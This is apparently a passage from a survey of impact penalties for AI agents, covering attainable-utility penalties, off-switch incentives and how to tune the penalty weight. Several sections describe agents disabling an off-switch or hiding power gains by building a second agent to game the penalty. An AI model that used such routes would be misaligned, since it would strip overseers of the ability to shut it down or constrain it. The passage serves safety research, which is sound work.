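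The term for the switch is −|p − p′|, where p and p′ are the agent's estimates, before and after its action, of the probability that the switch works. If an action lowers this probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the agent loses 0.35. It loses the same amount if it repairs a faulty switch and raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.95. Truncation would be better for this term, because people who want a working off-switch have no reason to discourage repairs. In any case, much of the agent's incentive comes from the deference term, which gives it 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission.

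*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline but aims to penalize only actions with negative effects. It judges those effects by values learned for imagined situations. This leaves the agent free to help. But if those values measured the agent's own prospects, they would give it no reason to accept shutdown.

### Penalizing only gains in power

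Alexander Turner, lead author on the AU work, later moved in the opposite direction. In essays he completed in 2020, he recalled introducing the absolute penalty in 2018 because it seemed to work, without a clear principled reason. He now explained it by saying that penalizing losses keeps the agent able to do the right thing later, and penalizing gains keeps people able to make the agent do so.

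He thought a penalty on gains would be enough for agents far more capable than people. He conjectured that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because an agent can achieve most goals better with more power. If this is right, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. Penalizing losses would then only hinder the agent, since a cautious plan often leaves it less able to collect reward than it could have been.

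Turner also stopped trusting separate auxiliary rewards, because a very capable agent might gain power without changing its auxiliary values. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is again 1 for each step on which the agent is running. The agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and, whenever the agent starts to pursue that reward, limits the agent's chances of survival to what they were before. The agent's measured ability to survive would stay the same, however much power it gained for its actual task.

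His solution was to use the agent's own task reward R as the auxiliary reward, since an agent cannot become better able to collect R without the attainable amount of R rising. The penalty for an action a in state s became

λ · max(E[V_R(sₐ)] − E[V_R(s₀)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, no-op))

where sₐ and s₀ are the next states after the action and after a no-op. Q_R(s, no-op) is the most reward the agent can collect if it does nothing for one step and then acts as well as possible. The numerator leaves out the reward that the agent receives immediately. It may therefore collect reward now, but it pays for putting itself in a better position to collect more later. The denominator is the cost of one step of inaction.

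In the off-switch world, the AU agent without rollouts disabled the switch for any λ up to 1. With the new formula, it did so only for λ up to 0.125. Turner tested the formula only in this environment.

### Objections to the own-reward version

Victoria Krakovna objected that this measure no longer prevents side effects. Random auxiliary rewards cover many outcomes that people might care about, while the agent's own reward covers only its task. If that reward captured everything people wanted, there would be no need for a side-effect penalty. Her example was an AI system that designs viruses. Letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic may not help the system design more viruses, in which case it would not be penalized. It would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at designing viruses.

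Turner agreed that the own-reward version would do poorly in SafeLife and called it "wildly inappropriate" for such problems. He had designed it for superintelligent agents, which he expected to avoid breaking vases as long as people had the power to punish them for it. He thought that a penalty that could not stop such an agent from seizing power could not control its smaller side effects either. Krakovna doubted that power-seeking would be the main danger, since pandemics and accidental nuclear war can happen without anyone trying to take over the world.

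The alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether the formula measures power at all. Suppose the environment is deterministic, R depends only on the state, and the agent takes the best action for its task. Then V_R(s) = R(s) + γV_R(sₐ), while Q_R(s, no-op) = R(s) + γV_R(s₀). Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the penalty's denominator is γ times its numerator. So whenever the best action beats doing nothing, the penalty is λ/γ, whether the agent is watering a plant or taking over a power station.

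Shah added up these penalties without discounting them, got an infinite total, and concluded that the agent could never follow the best policy forever. Discounting the penalties like the rewards makes the total finite, but the total still doesn't depend on how much power the agent gains. He also considered replacing the denominator with a constant, in a world that doesn't change during a no-op. The penalty is then effectively proportional to how good the agent's current state is for the task. He compared the result to methods that simply make an agent try less hard, and said he would rather use those directly because they are easier to understand.

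Krakovna feared that such an agent would either do nothing or pursue its reward without restraint, depending on λ. She suggested testing it on the task of putting a strawberry on a plate. At some value of λ, the agent should do just that, rather than switch directly from doing nothing to taking over the world as λ changes.

Turner accepted that Shah and others had made good arguments against his formulas, but he still thought the underlying idea made sense. His example was a factory manager whose boss asks for many paperclips this month but forbids him to increase production capacity or upgrade the machines. Shah replied that this instruction is clear only because the boss has named the forbidden actions. He was unsure whether the rule would cover repairing a broken machine, making people work longer hours or finding better steel. Without an answer for such cases, it is hard to say what a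 formula for gains in power should measure. Turner nonetheless thought there was a 65% chance that, for superhuman agents, penalizing gains under the agent's own reward is better than penalizing gains under other rewards.

He has since added a note to the essay withdrawing its assumption that a reward function specifies the goal an agent pursues. He now considers this a serious misconception about how training works. If a trained agent's goals differ from R, limiting its ability to collect R would not necessarily limit its ability to pursue those goals.

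### Hiding a gain

An agent can also game a measure that uses its own reward, R. Stuart Armstrong described an agent that builds a second agent to pursue R and restrain the first. Once the first agent can no longer affect how much R it will get, acting and doing nothing have the same value, so its penalty is zero from then on.

Turner had argued that the first agent would be penalized for the gain while building the second. Armstrong replied with a way to avoid this penalty. If the second agent is ready on time, it is programmed to restrain the first for one turn before starting on R. If the first agent pauses for a turn during construction, the second is ready one turn late and starts on R at once. Work on R begins at the same time in both cases, so continuing to build doesn't look better than pausing at any step. Turner largely agreed and suggested that the next weakness to fix was how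 the formula measures inaction.

Armstrong argued more broadly that an agent can hide a gain by restricting what it can do later. He was surprised that this did not work against the penalty on losses. A likely reason is that an agent that restricts itself only loses more options, which makes the loss larger.

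## Setting the scale and weight of the penalty

After choosing a baseline, a deviation measure and the changes to count, the designer must decide how much reward to subtract for a deviation. This depends on a scale and a weight. The scale converts raw deviations into a common unit, so that the same number means roughly the same amount of impact in different situations. The weight λ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit.

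RR needs little scaling because it always lies between 0 and 1, but AU has no natural unit. With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, the attainable reward can be as high as 10 if γ = 0.9 and 250 if γ = 0.996. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten also makes every penalty ten times larger. Without a separate scale, λ has to convert the units as well as set the penalty's weight, as Lindner and colleagues point out.

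### Dividing by what the agent could attain anyway

Turner and colleagues divide the AU penalty by the total reward that the agent could attain after a no-op:

SCALE(s) = Σᵣ Q_r(s, no-op)

Here Q_r(s, a) is the most reward the agent can collect under the auxiliary function r if it takes action a first. With R as the task reward, the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵣ |Q_r(s, a) − Q_r(s, no-op)| / SCALE(s)

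Dividing by SCALE expresses the change in attainable utility as a fraction of what the agent could attain after a no-op. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward function, and the agent could attain 100 after a no-op but only 90 after some action. The difference is 10 and SCALE is 100, so the penalty is 0.1λ. If the designer multiplies the auxiliary rewards by five, the difference becomes 50 and SCALE becomes 500, so the penalty stays the same.

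Adding a constant to the reward changes the scaled penalty. With γ = 0.99, an extra reward of 1 at every step raises both attainable totals by 100. The difference is still 10, but SCALE is now 200, so the scaled penalty is only 0.05λ. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, which removes the problem because the constant cancels out of every difference.

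Neither scale compensates for a change in the task reward. If the designer multiplies the task reward by 50, they must also multiply λ by 50 to keep the agent's behaviour the same. For example, a λ of 0.67 for a goal worth 1 corresponds to a λ of 33.5 for a goal worth 50.

SCALE also varies from state to state. A loss of 10 incurs a penalty of 0.1λ when the agent could attain 100, but 0.01λ when it could attain 1,000. So the more an agent can attain, the smaller the penalty for a change of the same size.

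The discount factor γ also matters because it determines how large a penalty the agent receives for moving around. Suppose an auxiliary function gives a reward only at one distant place. Each step towards that place multiplies the attainable reward by 1/γ, an increase of 11% with γ = 0.9 and 0.4% with γ = 0.996. With an absolute penalty, a ten-step walk adds a total penalty of about 1.1λ in the first case and 0.04λ in the second. Turner and colleagues found that a low γ led to large penalties for movement. In Box, the agent did best with γ at about 0.996. With γ closer to 1, it needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

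### Why the agent never finishes when λ is above 1

In most of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which also ends the episode. The agent can't collect auxiliary reward after that, so all its auxiliary values drop to zero. The difference from a no-op then equals SCALE, so the fraction is 1 and the agent's reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ.

At the default λ of 0.67, the agent still gains 0.33 by finishing. If λ is above 1, it loses reward by finishing and loses none by doing nothing, so it never ends the episode at the goal. This happens in every such world, whatever random auxiliary functions the agent has. For a goal worth 50, the limit on λ would be 50.

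This gives the designer an upper bound on λ, but the bound comes from how the episode ends and has little to do with side effects. An agent that destroyed all its options without ending the episode would incur the same λ as one that finished its task harmlessly.

The bound also helps explain why the AU agent without rollouts left the switch alone in Off-switch only when λ was above 1. In the earlier off-switch calculation, dividing by SCALE reduces the penalty for disabling the switch to about 0.004λ, which would not deter the agent even at λ = 10. The agent more likely left the switch alone because the goal was no longer worth reaching.

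### The same weight under different baselines

The effect of a given λ depends on the baseline. With the inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty for a lasting change at every step until the episode ends, while with the stepwise inaction baseline it receives one only when it makes the change.

Krakovna and colleagues used episodes of 20 steps in Vase, with a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Take an episode of that length and a change that gives a deviation of 0.5 for as long as it lasts. Without discounting, and with an absolute penalty, the total cost is:

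| What the agent does | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the change at step 1 and leaves it | 10λ | 0.5λ |
| Makes the change at step 1 and undoes it at step 2 | 0.5λ | 1λ |
| Makes the change at step 20 | 0.5λ | 0.5λ |

If the change earns a reward of 50 and the agent leaves it in place from step 1, the reward equals the penalty at λ = 5 under the inaction baseline and at λ = 100 under the stepwise baseline. A weight that works with one baseline can therefore be twenty times too high or too low with the other.

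The second row shows the incentive for offsetting. Undoing the change reduces the agent's total penalty by 9.5λ under the inaction baseline but adds 0.5λ under the stepwise baseline. The inaction baseline also penalizes late damage less. A change at step 20 incurs a twentieth of the penalty for the same change at step 1, so an agent that can choose when to cause a side effect has a reason to wait.

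The total penalty also depends on the length of the episode. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, a penalty repeated at every step adds up to 100 times its single-step value, compared with about 18 times over 20 steps. A designer who tunes λ in short episodes under the inaction baseline would have to lower it for a longer task. The stepwise baseline avoids repeated penalties for lasting changes, though the agent still receives a new penalty for every further action that changes its options.

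### How researchers chose their weights

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each environment. They kept the value with the highest average hidden performance score over the last 100 training episodes. A designer who had such a score for a real task could train the agent on it directly and would not need a side-effect penalty.

Turner and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ for the attainable utility (AU) agent without rollouts and counted how often it finished the task and how often it caused the side effect. In Box, the agent pushed the box into the corner when λ was small and stopped finishing the task when λ was above 1. At values in between, it finished the task without the side effect. They concluded that a designer can apparently start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying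 an agent that isn't cautious enough.

Turner and colleagues' ablation gives some evidence that a good scale makes the weight easier to choose, since the full AU agent passed in all five worlds with the same λ of 0.67. But the worlds were all small, had a task reward of 1 and lasted at most 20 steps, so this doesn't show that 0.67 would work elsewhere. They suggest that λ loosely expresses how badly the designer thinks the task reward may be misspecified, which helps a designer decide whether to set λ higher or lower but doesn't determine its exact value.

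### A hard limit or a weighted trade-off

In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), Alexander Turner, posting as TurnTrout, compares two ways of choosing among complete plans. With a hard limit, the agent picks the highest-utility plan whose impact stays within the limit. With a weighted trade-off, it picks the plan that maximizes utility − λ · impact. Turner works with 1/λ, the amount of impact the agent will accept for one more unit of utility.

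His example uses money as utility and working hours as impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, tending a garden pays $15 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four hours. Nobody should choose the garden, because mowing pays more for the same time. The newspaper route pays $25 more than mowing but takes three more hours, so the switch from mowing to newspapers comes at 3/25 hours per dollar, or about $8.33 an hour. The route's average pay of $11.25 an hour is the wrong threshold because it ignores what mowing would have paid. For example, someone who values an hour at $10 nets $10 from mowing and $5 from the newspapers.

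A hard limit doesn't weigh extra hours against extra pay, so anyone with a four-hour limit takes the newspaper route, however little the last three hours add. Suppose there were also a two-hour job paying $21. A person with a two-hour limit would take it for the extra dollar, but no value of λ would make it the best choice. Lindner and colleagues describe λ as the value at which the weighted problem has the same solution as a constrained one, but the two-hour job shows that some limits have no such value.

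TurnTrout prefers the weighted version to a hard limit because, as the designer loosens the setting, the agent tends to switch to a catastrophic plan later. Suppose a reasonable plan has a utility of 0.9 and an impact of 1, and a catastrophic plan has a utility of 1.0 and an impact of 10. With a hard limit, the agent switches to the catastrophic plan once the limit reaches 10. With the weighted version, it switches only once 1/λ reaches 90, because the catastrophic plan adds nine units of impact for only 0.1 more utility.

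With a weighted penalty, unlike a hard limit, a large enough reward can outweigh any impact. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, therefore use a bounded task utility whose maximum the agent can get close to without much difficulty, and leave the penalty unbounded.

### Loosening the weight in small steps

TurnTrout's method is to start with so high a λ that the agent does nothing, and to lower it gradually until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if a reasonable plan becomes the best choice well before a catastrophic one does. He measures the margin with a buffer α. The value of 1/λ at which a catastrophe could first be the best plan must be at least 1 + α times the value by which the agent has found a reasonable plan. If utility lies between 0 and 1, a sufficient condition is

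(impact of the smallest catastrophe / impact of the largest reasonable plan) × utility gap ≥ 1 + α

where the utility gap is the difference between the best and the worst reasonable plan. If every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the gap is 0.3, the left side is 3 and the buffer is 2.

Suppose the largest reasonable plan has an impact of 1 and the smallest catastrophe has an impact of 10. A plan that falls short of reasonable has at least 0.3 less utility than the best reasonable plan, and its impact is at most 1 lower, so the agent prefers the best reasonable plan once λ falls below 0.3. A catastrophe has a utility of at most 1 and a penalty of at least 10λ, so it can't score higher than doing nothing until λ falls below 0.1. The agent therefore picks a reasonable plan when λ is between 0.1 and 0.3.

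The designer doesn't have to list every plan or know how much task reward a particular catastrophe would yield. But the buffer is relative, so the starting point must be safe. A designer who began at λ = 0.05 in this example would already have passed the useful range. TurnTrout suggests starting with 1/λ equal to the impact of making one paperclip and increasing 1/λ by that amount each time.

The condition on impact is hard to meet with the measures described earlier. In the egg example, cracking three eggs already brings undiscounted RR to 0.875 out of a possible 1, so the ratio of impacts for a lasting change is at most 1.14 instead of 10. With UR the ratio is exactly 1. Scaled AU has a similar problem when the task ends the episode, since finishing is penalized as much as losing every option in a single step. AU can do better in a task that doesn't end the episode, but only if the auxiliary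 functions respond much more strongly to catastrophes than to ordinary work.

The bound on utility matters just as much. Suppose the designer has misspecified the task reward, and a catastrophe with an impact of 10 has a utility of 4. At λ = 0.35, the catastrophe has a net value of 0.5, while a reasonable plan with a utility of 0.7 and an impact of 1 has a net value of 0.35. The agent therefore picks the catastrophe before λ reaches the supposedly safe range.

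The proof also assumes a fixed, finite set of plans and an agent that always picks the best one. A learning agent may discover new plans or misjudge their impact. TurnTrout concedes that any estimate of the ratio between catastrophic and reasonable impacts will be informal, but thinks it at least directs attention to the right quantity.

### When the useful range is narrow or missing

Armstrong and Levinstein had warned against this kind of tuning three years earlier. A designer might lower λ a million times while the agent does nothing, then skip the safe range on the next step and land in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues make the same objection to lowering λ by a fixed amount. If the useful range is 0.3 to 0.1, a designer who starts at 10 and subtracts 0.5 each time goes from 0.5 to 0 and misses it. Halving λ each time would not miss it, because the top of the range is more than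 twice the bottom. But a designer can rely on halving only after establishing how wide the range is.

There may also be no useful range of λ. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which nobody switched the AI on. If people notice that the AI has done anything, they may report and discuss it, which could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. A capable agent could predict these consequences, so even a modest success would count as a large impact. The agent would then either do nothing or, at a lower λ, accept large impacts in general.

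Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in chaotic environments. A robot may change the weather weeks later just by moving around. If the penalty counts such changes, the robot will do nothing unless λ is small, but then the penalty may no longer keep it from causing a hurricane. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the detailed effects of its actions.

It may also be hard to tell when λ has become too low. *Low impact agency* points out that the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designer doesn't, so an unsafe weight can look safe during tuning. Unless a buffer has been proven, good behaviour so far is therefore weak evidence that the next reduction is safe. A proven buffer would let the designer stop at the first useful plan without having to recognize the danger.

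Armstrong and Levinstein instead propose keeping the penalty strict and exempting the effect that people want. For example, the contents of the AI's messages might not count as impact, although nothing would then make the messages safe. They also describe two AIs that help aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each assesses its impact as if the other were switched off. The laser can't deflect the asteroid with only one coordinate, so both AIs can give the right answer under a strict penalty.

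In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalized language-model agents for breaking specific rules, such as checking a precondition before acting. These penalties are not deviation measures, since they involve no baseline. Without a task reward, task success fell to zero in every training run, because the easiest way to break no rules is to do nothing. When Li and Shi kept the task reward and also gave credit for following the rules, the agents completed most tasks with almost no violations.

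A designer can also keep adjusting the weight during use. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise or lower the weight of an AU-style penalty according to observed losses, so that the long-run loss rate meets a chosen target.
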